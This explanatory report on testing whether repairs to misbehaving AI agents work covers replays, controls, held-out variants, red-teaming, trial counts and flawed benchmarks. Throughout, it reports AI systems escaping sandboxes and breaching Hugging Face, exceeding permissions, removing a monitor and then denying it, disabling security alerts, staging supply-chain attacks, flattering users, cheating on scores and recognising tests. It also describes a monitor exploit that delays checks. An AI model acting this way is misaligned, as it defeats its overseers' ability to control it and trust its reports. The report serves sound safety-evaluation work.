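OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded July activity from the Hugging Face breach to its current monitors, as part of the monitoring work it described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to Business Today, the monitors in the replay raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* adds that OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to step in.

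This result is more precise than the one from July, but it comes from a single incident that OpenAI already understood in detail. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it used hindsight from the investigation to improve a monitor's detection of this type of behaviour. If the later monitors incorporate that work, the replay shows that they detect an attack they were partly built to detect. OpenAI also carried out the reconstruction itself and has published no independent validation, as Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* notes.

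The replay also cannot show what staff would have done with the warning. During the September incident, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, yet the run continued for about two and a half hours. Recorded agents cannot react to an intervention, whereas live agents might have looked for a way around it.

### Running the unrepaired system through the same test

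If a live replay produces no failure, the remedy may work, or, as OpenAI warned of its July replay, the test may not have reproduced the fault. Developers can tell which by running the unrepaired system through the same test under the same conditions. They often leave out this control, perhaps because they already know that the old system fails, but without it they don't know whether that system fails in the test.

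Suppose the company with the invented agent replays its 12 recorded failures once each. The unrepaired agent misbehaves again in six of them, and the repaired agent in none. An agent that still failed half the time would get through all 12 cleanly in only 0.02% of attempts (0.5^12), so luck is a poor explanation. If the unrepaired agent had misbehaved in only one of the 12, however, the same clean result would mean much less:

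(11 ÷ 12)^12 = about 35%

An unrepaired agent would therefore have about a one in three chance of producing the same clean record. The company should also not tell the people scoring the sessions which version they are scoring, since some cases will require judgement.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI ran the right kind of comparison. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure while attempting them. It compared the bare research setup with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, and reported that the tendency to attack infrastructure "can drop over 100x" in the ChatGPT setup. A drop that large is measurable only if the model misbehaves often enough without the remedy, so the test evidently reproduced the failure. It also measured what the model did,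 which neither replay measured. However, OpenAI did not report the number of runs or either of the two rates, and "can drop" may describe the best case. The improvement also depends on the ChatGPT setup, so it would not carry over to an environment without it.

A monitor also needs a control run on ordinary sessions, because one that raised an alarm at everything would pass every replay. Diario TI reports that false alarms keep OpenAI from running alerts around the clock on all its work. Only alerts about frontier training can wake staff at any hour, and alerts about most other activity wait for working hours. The Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation. If alerts about evaluations also wait for working hours, one raised 30 minutes after an escape at night might not reach anyone until the morning.

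### Changing the situation

A developer can make a replay pass by fixing only the recorded case. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi responded to the July redeployment by arguing that learning from each failure can work if it leads a developer to the underlying problem, but that patching one marginal issue after another is like sitting on a time bomb.

Testers can check for this with held-out variants, which are new versions of the trigger situation that nobody used in building the remedy. For the invented agent, they could change who refuses the permission, how politely they refuse, which system the permission is for, and how far into the task the refusal comes. Someone outside the repair team should write the variants and keep them secret. Once the team has used a variant to adjust the remedy, that variant is no longer held out, and the testers need a new one.

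The variants should stay close to whatever seems to cause the failure, and the records can show what that is. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the breach none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they had improvised to coordinate their work. Allowing for the size of each group, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

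(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) = about 47

OpenAI also found that the agents behind the breach had used extremely large amounts of reasoning effort. A good set of variants would therefore consist mostly of tasks that look impossible and let the agents work on them at length. Thousands of trials on easy tasks could pass without recreating the conditions that led to the failure.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could find training methods that correct known faults in other models. They tested these remedies on a large scale, with measures hidden from the agents that designed them. The ten faults included deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent proposed a method,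 used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score came from three to five benchmarks for the fault in question. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect result the training had closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

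A model that improved from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the shares closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 53%, but its geometric mean would be zero. An agent could therefore score well only by making progress on every version of the fault that the benchmarks covered.

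Chen and colleagues then checked the methods in three ways that the agents had not optimised for. They tested each fault on a hidden benchmark, which the operating system blocked the agents from accessing. They ran audits with Petri, a tool that stages conversations of up to five turns to provoke bad behaviour. They also applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The leading method beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmarks for all ten faults. Results on the Petri audits improved for almost every fault and length of conversation, and the gains carried over to the larger models.

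In a side experiment, the agents optimised against only one benchmark, and the improvement did not generalise. A team that builds its remedy around a single recorded incident before a restart is in much the same position, and should expect a similar result unless it trains or designs against a wider range of cases.

The main results fall short of what a restart should require. Chen and colleagues showed that the repaired models were better than the untreated ones, but a restart condition has to limit how often the failure still occurs. They also did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. In an early trial on a much more capable system, Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours improving an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65% in a Petri audit of all ten faults, against 72% for the released model. That is impressive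 for about 2,400 training examples, but the researchers had used the same kind of audit to select that version.

### Whether narrow fixes generalise

Other recent work is less encouraging, particularly about agents. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate one that ignored safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but what the models learned from the safe teacher transferred considerably less well to new tasks. The paper attributes this to the complicated ways in which safe behaviour depends on the task, so more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough.

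The invented agent shows how this could happen. When it is sorting mail, accepting a refusal means leaving a letter where it is. In the payroll system, a refusal might arrive halfway through a set of payments, and the agent would have to stop without leaving some staff unpaid, which training on mail sorting would not teach it to do.

A fix that works in conversation can also fail when the model takes actions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a misaligned model on human feedback. The model then behaved well in chat but not as an agent. If the original failure happened while a model was using tools, the held-out variants should give it the same tools rather than just ask what it would do after a refusal.

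Test results can also depend on the form of the input. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports attempts to repair Gemma3-4B, a small Google model that accepts text and images, after narrow training had made it misaligned. Further training on harmless examples and direct changes to the model's internal activity each reduced the bad behaviour, but neither removed it completely. Tests that included images revealed substantially more misalignment than tests with text alone. A developer that tested such a repair only with text would have overestimated how well it worked.

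*ClawSafety* (2026) summarises work by Plaut, who found that safety training in agents persisted when developers later trained them to be more helpful. This is evidence that a fix can survive later changes, but it doesn't show that the fix works in new situations.

The studies may be compatible. Chen and colleagues mostly used short tests of well-known faults and optimised against several versions of each fault, while the more pessimistic results concern new tasks and new settings. Together, the studies suggest that a broad remedy may generalise, but a developer cannot assume that it will.

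Repairs may also be harder to check if AI agents do the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both to propose methods and to check the code for rule-breaking, so the checks might have had the same blind spots as the proposals. Their hidden benchmarks gave some protection because they tested the methods on data not used to develop them, but developers can't build such benchmarks for faults that nobody knows how to measure.

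### Having people and models attack the remedy

Held-out variants cover only situations the testers thought of. In adversarial testing, people or models try to cause the failure again by any means they can find. This is the best test of a barrier, because a capable model may also look for gaps in it.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week review at OpenAI by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, and a possible way for coding agents to get around security limits and act with their users' full permissions.

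Some of the flaws were simple. According to Diario TI, the monitor checked a session only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could delay the check indefinitely by continuing to work. A replay of the Hugging Face breach would not have exposed that flaw unless the agents in July had happened to exploit it.

The researchers tested the system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it, so their findings may not apply to the monitors OpenAI used in October. But the repairs need their own tests. METR originally wrote in its notice that OpenAI had fixed every flaw, then amended the notice on 29 October. OpenAI now says it has fixed most of the flaws and is still working on one.

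A model may also interfere with a safeguard during ordinary work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* relays a report by The Verge on two such cases. In the first, OpenAI's Astra model was working from a reference example that had no monitor, so it removed the monitoring from the user's code and then denied doing so. In the second, an agent remembered an old instruction not to send Slack messages to OpenAI's team and used it as a reason to turn off security alerts. When the remedy is a monitor, testers should therefore give the model a realistic opportunity to disable it. In voluntary guidance issued on 16 October, three US government agencies likewise urge operators to red-team their control measures before deploying them.

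One successful attack proves that a gap exists, but a failed attempt proves much less. Counting failed attempts has limited value. Attackers choose what to try, so their success rate does not estimate how often the system will fail in normal use. The company may also learn no more from six hundred attempts with the same trick than it did from the first.

An unsuccessful attack is more informative when the attackers put more effort into it. The developer should report who the attackers were, what they knew about the remedy, what access they had and how long they worked. OpenAI's long-running model needed an hour to get out of its sandbox, so a team that gave up after an hour would have worked only about as long as the model did. If the attackers also cannot break the control, the unrepaired system that is known to fail, their failure to break the repaired one is not reassuring.

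### Looking for new faults

A regression test checks whether a change has damaged something that worked before. Remedies often have side effects, as Anthropic found when the classifier that ended the Fable 5 dispute blocked harmless programming requests more often. The invented agent might learn to accept refusals so readily that it abandons a task whenever a computer responds slowly, or it might ask for permission so often that staff start to approve requests without reading them. The second fault would undermine the permission system the repair was meant to protect.

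To guard against side effects, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. In the trial with Claude Opus 4.8, where the agent worked on all ten faults at once, they also rejected methods that significantly worsened any of them, or that made the model refuse more harmless requests or suspect more often that it was being tested. They acknowledge that their methods may still harm abilities they did not measure.

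Their rule for general abilities favors the remedy when the results are uncertain. It disqualifies a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model (the range of values compatible with its result) lies entirely below that of the untreated model. Suppose the invented agent completes 90 of 100 ordinary tasks before the repair and 84 of 100 afterwards. The intervals, roughly 84% to 96% and 77% to 91%, overlap, so the agent would pass, although the repair may have lowered its success rate by as much as 15 percentage points. In a restart decision, the operator would do better to state the largest loss it can accept and require enough trials to rule out a larger one.

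Real work is a good source of regression tests because it includes requests that nobody would think to invent. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a method called Deployment Simulation. The researchers took about 1.3 million anonymised conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next response, which let them estimate how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. Where the frequency of a fault changed significantly between versions, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. It also revealed a fault that nobody had been looking for, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator and told users that it had run a search.

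The researchers fixed their predictions for one of the four models, GPT-5.4, before looking at real usage, which makes that part of the result more convincing. But the method tests a single response to an existing conversation, so it may miss a fault that appears only after an agent has worked alone for several hours.

The most troublesome side effect is that the model learns to hide the original failure. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* points out that a model that seems to have stopped scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own) may only have learned to conceal it better. OpenAI looks for such aims in the model's written reasoning, but this works only if training has not taught the model to leave them out. According to Diario TI, the company therefore leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags something during training. A developer that does train against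 a monitor's warnings should check afterwards whether the model's reasoning still matches what it does, because if it doesn't, the reasoning has become less reliable evidence of whether the remedy worked.

Regression tests also have to be rerun after later adjustments. OpenAI made the first version of its July safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt users less. It says the tuning has not weakened them, but the replay it described took place before access returned, so it does not cover those changes.

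### How many trials are enough

A common rule of thumb for how many trials a test needs is that n independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n.

Suppose the company wants to show that its repair has made failures ten times rarer. If it tests the agent in ordinary sessions, it has to show that the overall rate has fallen from 0.02% to 0.002%:

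3 ÷ 0.00002 = 150,000 sessions

That is two and a half times as many as in the company's original records. If it tests only refusals, it has to show that the rate has fallen from 5% to 0.5%:

3 ÷ 0.005 = 600 refusals

The exact figure is 598. The two tests provide almost the same evidence, because refusals occur in 0.4% of ordinary sessions, so 150,000 sessions would contain about 600 of them. The other 149,400 sessions would provide very little information about this fault.

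Each failure during the test increases the number of trials needed to support the same claim:

| Failures seen | Refusals needed to show a rate below 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 598 |
| 1 | about 950 |
| 2 | about 1,260 |
| 3 | about 1,550 |

The company has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for 598 refusals, sees one failure and then extends the test to 950, an agent with a failure rate of exactly 0.5% has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

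The restart conditions for the invented agent allowed three failures in 600 refusals, a less demanding standard than the table's. Three in 600 is 0.5%, but with so few failures the true rate could be as high as 1.3%. If the agent passed with exactly three failures, the company could be 95% confident only that failures had become nearly four times rarer. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 15% of the time. The company can reasonably accept this limit if the filter behind the agent has passed its own test, but it should not claim to have proved a tenfold improvement.

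A stricter condition can also reject a remedy that works. If the company requires 598 clean refusals, an agent that has improved exactly tenfold will fail the test 95% of the time, and one that has improved a hundredfold will still fail about one time in four. A larger test that tolerates a few failures is less likely to reject a good remedy, but it takes longer.

Regression tests need many trials because nobody knows in advance what would trigger a new fault. If the repaired agent completes 3,000 ordinary sessions without a new problem, the 95% upper limit on the rate of new faults is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. The fault that caused the pause occurred in 0.02% of sessions, so the company could not yet rule out that its repair had introduced a fault five times as common.

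Trying several remedies creates another problem. Suppose the company tests five remedies, none of them good enough, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of them passes is:

1 − 0.95^5 = about 23%

The company can deal with this by testing the winner again on fresh variants. A remedy that won by luck would then have to be lucky a second time, which lowers the chance of a wrong result to about 1%. Chen and colleagues faced a much larger version of this problem because each of their winning scores was the best of roughly 150, and so probably too high. They used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods and kept the Petri audits for the final test. Their agents also learned to exploit luck, and 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that the researchers confirmed consisted of resubmitting the same method in the hope of a better score.

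### When the numbers mislead

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, that the company has identified the trigger correctly and that the test resembles real use. The result will look just as precise if any of these assumptions is false.

Trials are not independent if they are copies of one another. Suppose the testers write 20 situations and reword each about 30 times to reach 598 trials. If the agent responds the same way to every wording of a situation, the company really has only 20 trials. Twenty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 14%, so the agent could still fail in 5% of refusals. The testers should report how many different situations they used and check whether failures cluster in a few of them.

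The trigger may be narrower than the company thinks. If all 12 original failures occurred in the 60 refusals where the agent could also open the shared folder of passwords, its failure rate was 20% in those cases and zero elsewhere. If only one test refusal in ten includes the folder, 598 test refusals without a failure contain about 60 relevant trials. That is enough to show that the rate in those cases has fallen from 20% to below about 5%, a fourfold improvement instead of the tenfold one the company wanted. The test should therefore include a folder of dummy passwords, even though the company has removed the real ones.

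The starting rate is uncertain too. Twelve failures in 240 refusals are compatible with a true rate from about 2.6% to 8.6%. If the true rate was 3%, bringing it below 0.5% is a sixfold improvement. Running the unrepaired agent through several hundred test refusals would give the company a more precise baseline.

That control is also the best check on the other assumptions. In 598 refusals, the unrepaired agent should fail about 30 times. If the trigger involves the folder and the test mostly leaves the folder out, the agent will fail only about 12 times, which should prompt the testers to look for what the test is missing.

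The control can also reveal that the test is unrealistic. The tasks may be too short, the agent may have too little time to reason, or it may recognise that it is being tested and behave better. Suppose the unrepaired agent fails in only 1% of test refusals, against 5% in real use. If the repaired agent then never failed in the test, the result would show only that the failure rate had at least halved, from 1% to below 0.5%. More trials of the same kind would make that figure more precise but the test no more realistic. The company should first change the test until the unrepaired agent fails about as often as it did in real use.

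## Why a better benchmark score does not show a fix

A rise in scores on well-known benchmarks is weak evidence of a fix. The original failure may be too rare to affect the average, or the score may mainly reflect general ability. The benchmark may also be faulty, or its answers may have leaked into the model's training. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does in real use. Benchmark scores are convenient because a paused developer usually has them already, while a purpose-built test of the trigger situation takes weeks to design and run.

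### Rare failures and averages

Suppose the company with the invented agent runs it on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks with the same mix of situations as its ordinary work. Refusals occur in 0.4% of ordinary sessions, so only four of the tasks include one. The unrepaired agent misbehaves after 5% of refusals, and the chance that it passes all four is:

0.95^4 = about 81%

A complete fix would hardly change the score either. The unrepaired agent should fail an average of 0.2 tasks because of the fault (5% of four), so removing the fault raises the expected score by:

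0.2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.02 percentage points

If the agent passes about 90% of the other tasks, switching to a new sample of 1,000 similar tasks would typically change its score by about one percentage point through chance alone, which is nearly 50 times the effect of the fix.

The average can even rise while the fault gets worse. If an upgrade raised the agent's pass rate on the other tasks from 90% to 92% but also raised its failure rate after a refusal from 5% to 10%, the benchmark score would go up by almost two points.

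The score also depends on how the benchmark marks the four tasks with a refusal. If it checks only whether the work got done, an agent earns the mark by getting round the refusal. A successful repair would then lower the score, because the repaired agent would accept the refusal and lose the mark.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model can also get good overall results when nobody has measured the fault. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout the next day and recognised the problem over the weekend. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version, a process that took about 24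 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not stop the update. Results generally looked good on the company's fixed sets of test questions, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. So did the results of an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions and usage. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it.

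Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good numbers and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a particularly poor check for sycophancy because people often like being agreed with. The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI used the same kind of ratings to judge A/B tests. Training had therefore pushed the model to score well on one of the measures OpenAI used to approve it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have combined to weaken the reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

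Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test results look good. It planned an early trial for volunteers and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. The company also promised changes to its training methods and system prompts in its first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

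A sycophancy test is the right kind of evidence for later updates if it can detect the April fault. OpenAI could check this by running the test on the withdrawn version, but it did not say in its May account whether it had done so.

### Scores that follow general ability

Scores on some tests that developers describe as safety benchmarks rise whenever models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this was. They applied principal component analysis to the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning to find the single scale along which the models differed most. This scale accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, and a model's position on it was its capability score.

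They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
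| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 0.82. ETHICS scores were therefore about as closely related to general capability as scores on these two exams are to each other. A developer could raise its ETHICS score by training a larger model and then present the higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

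The negative figure for sycophancy means that the more capable models in the study were usually more sycophantic. General ability was therefore a misleading sign of progress in reducing sycophancy.

Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may correlate more closely with capability than scores on tests of how a model tends to act, though they warn against assuming this without measuring it. This is another reason to test, before a restart, what an agent does after a refusal as well as what it knows about permissions.

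These correlations are dated, because the study covered models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama-3 70B. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 and found a more mixed pattern. Capability, as measured by two knowledge tests, had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary retail tasks but only 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, meaning that more capable models tended to behave worse in them.

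Adding newer models moved the correlation for blackmail and leaks to −0.16 and the one for jailbreaks to 0.34, although both changes could be due to chance. These results do not support a general rule that more capable models are either safer or less safe. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, likewise concludes that gains in capability and safety are only partly correlated. It also reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvement would predict, which is a reason to prefer a targeted remedy to waiting for a better model.

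Safety benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. Wang and colleagues ranked 18 models on three of them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can identify unsafe behaviour in recorded sessions, the same model recognised only 4% of the harmless sessions as harmless, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can do well partly because it is incompetent. The score is therefore a poor guide for a restart decision, where failed attempts should also count against the system.

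R-Judge's main score has a different weakness. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe sessions that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the sessions are unsafe, so a program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Its score is:

(2 × 0.527 × 1) ÷ (0.527 + 1) = about 0.69

Five of the 21 real models that produced usable results scored lower, even though all of them could distinguish the two kinds of session to some extent. A developer repairing a monitor could improve a score like this by making the monitor raise the alarm more often, without making it better at telling good behaviour from bad.

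### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld in September 2026

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, but withheld it after safety tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, internal testing found that the model was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes continued without asking for permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done.

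The improvement and the fault may be connected. The model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance an agent's ability to push through obstacles against keeping it within its permitted scope. A benchmark that rewards finished tasks measures persistence, and an agent may get full marks on it even if it exceeded its permissions to finish.

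The UK AI Security Institute had found a similar pattern in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In its simulations, Astra carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other systems depend on) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which went through fewer tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, because it considered the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these tests, so the figures do not predict how often customers would see such an attack.

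OpenAI was right not to let the gain in capability outweigh the results on scope and honest reporting, and it said it would investigate the cause of the regression. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September was a different model, so closing the network gap in that case is not evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra is ready.

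OpenAI would need separate evidence on each fault before releasing GPT-6.1 Astra or a successor. It would need to test whether the model stops when it can't finish a task without exceeding its permissions, and whether its reports match the record of its actions. It could run the same tests on the withheld version as a control. In the remarks the press quoted, Jain described the faults but gave no failure rates, so outsiders have no figures to compare a later model with.

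### Faulty and leaked tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark that OpenAI published in August 2024, has 500 tasks taken from real open-source software. In each task, a model receives a description of a fault and writes a repair, which hidden tests then check.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). The most common fault was a test that required details the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working code.

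Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them from the description alone, the highest honest score would be about 84%. Correcting the faulty tests could then raise a model's score by several points without any change to the model.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers during training, a problem known as contamination. It had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with up to 15 turns for each task. All three sometimes reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, although OpenAI used another model to check for this. In separate tests, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, it recalled which later version of the software had introduced a setting that the hidden tests required but the task description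 did not.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post based on a check of the whole set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

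The most relevant fault for a restart is low coverage, where the tests check too little to catch an incomplete repair. Engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, while AI agents reviewing the tasks under human supervision named it in 4.1%. Someone testing the invented agent could make the same mistake by checking only whether it responds politely when refused. An agent that apologised and then logged in with a password from the shared folder would pass that test.

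A reported gain can be real despite these faults. Overly strict tests make scores too low, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* regards the recent audits as a sign that researchers are correcting their methods. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Safety benchmarks with public questions can also leak into training data. Before accepting a higher score as evidence for a restart, the person deciding should ask whether the developer checked for contamination and whether anyone changed the benchmark between the two runs.

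### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model with this awareness might behave well in the test and return to the original failure in real use. It may also take more risks in a simulation than in real use, because it believes the simulation has no consequences. The UK institute noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of Astra's behaviour in the supply-chain tests.

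*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, and the share of answers that pointed to a test became the record's score. The researchers calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing would give 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families the researchers followed, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

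The result shows what models can do when asked, but not that they think about tests unprompted or act on the thought. The measurements also depend partly on which records are chosen. In a separate experiment with real-use sessions, which model had produced a session accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores.

Checking whether a model mentions being tested is easier, but unreliable. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models, whose internal activity researchers can inspect. In every model, they found a pattern of activity that distinguished test questions from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of test questions showed no sign of this awareness, and the internal signal poorly predicted which responses would mention being tested. A transcript with no mention of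 testing is therefore weak evidence that the model believed the situation was real.

Frequent mentions of being tested can also prevent an assessment. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model frequently said it was being tested. If restarting requires an outside assessment, the operator could find nobody willing to do one.

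Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it is aware of being tested. Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to say it was being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the model then, in some cases, became more likely to misbehave when given a tempting opportunity. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of open models and saw at most small changes in their answers. It also cites Deckenbach and colleagues, whose results suggest that what a model has learned about tests in training may make it behave more safely even if it never mentions them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) refers to a study of 25 models in which only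 five differed by more than 1% in how readily they complied in different contexts.

Researchers may disagree partly because they use "evaluation awareness" to mean different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares six ways of measuring awareness in open models and finds that the results barely correlate. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that a model's behaviour depends on what kind of test it thinks it is taking, so an overall rate of awareness can mislead. A developer cannot assume that evaluation awareness does not affect its model because it did not affect a different model, or because one measure of awareness is low.

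Awareness is a particular problem for a restart because it can change during the repair. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Suppose the invented agent never misbehaves when it recognises a test and fails after 5% of refusals when it doesn't. If the old version recognises 40% of the test sessions and the retrained version recognises 80%, their measured failure rates are:

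old version: 60% × 5% = 3%

retrained version: 20% × 5% = 1%

The failure rate on the test appears to have fallen by two-thirds, but in real use the unrepaired and retrained agents both still fail after 5% of refusals. Running the unrepaired agent as a control would show that the test can reproduce the failure, but not that the retrained agent had become better at spotting the test.

The company should therefore measure how often both versions recognise that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The institute counts how often a model mentions, without being prompted, that it is being tested, and separately asks it to distinguish tests from real use. It also runs tasks based on real use inside its test environment, which helps show whether the task or the environment reveals the test. If the retrained agent recognises tests much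 more often than the old one, the company should make the test more realistic before relying on the lower failure rate.

### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful despite these problems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that people reuse the same tests to keep results comparable. A regulator can therefore compare a repaired model with its predecessor and with other companies' models, which costs much less than designing a new test for every incident.

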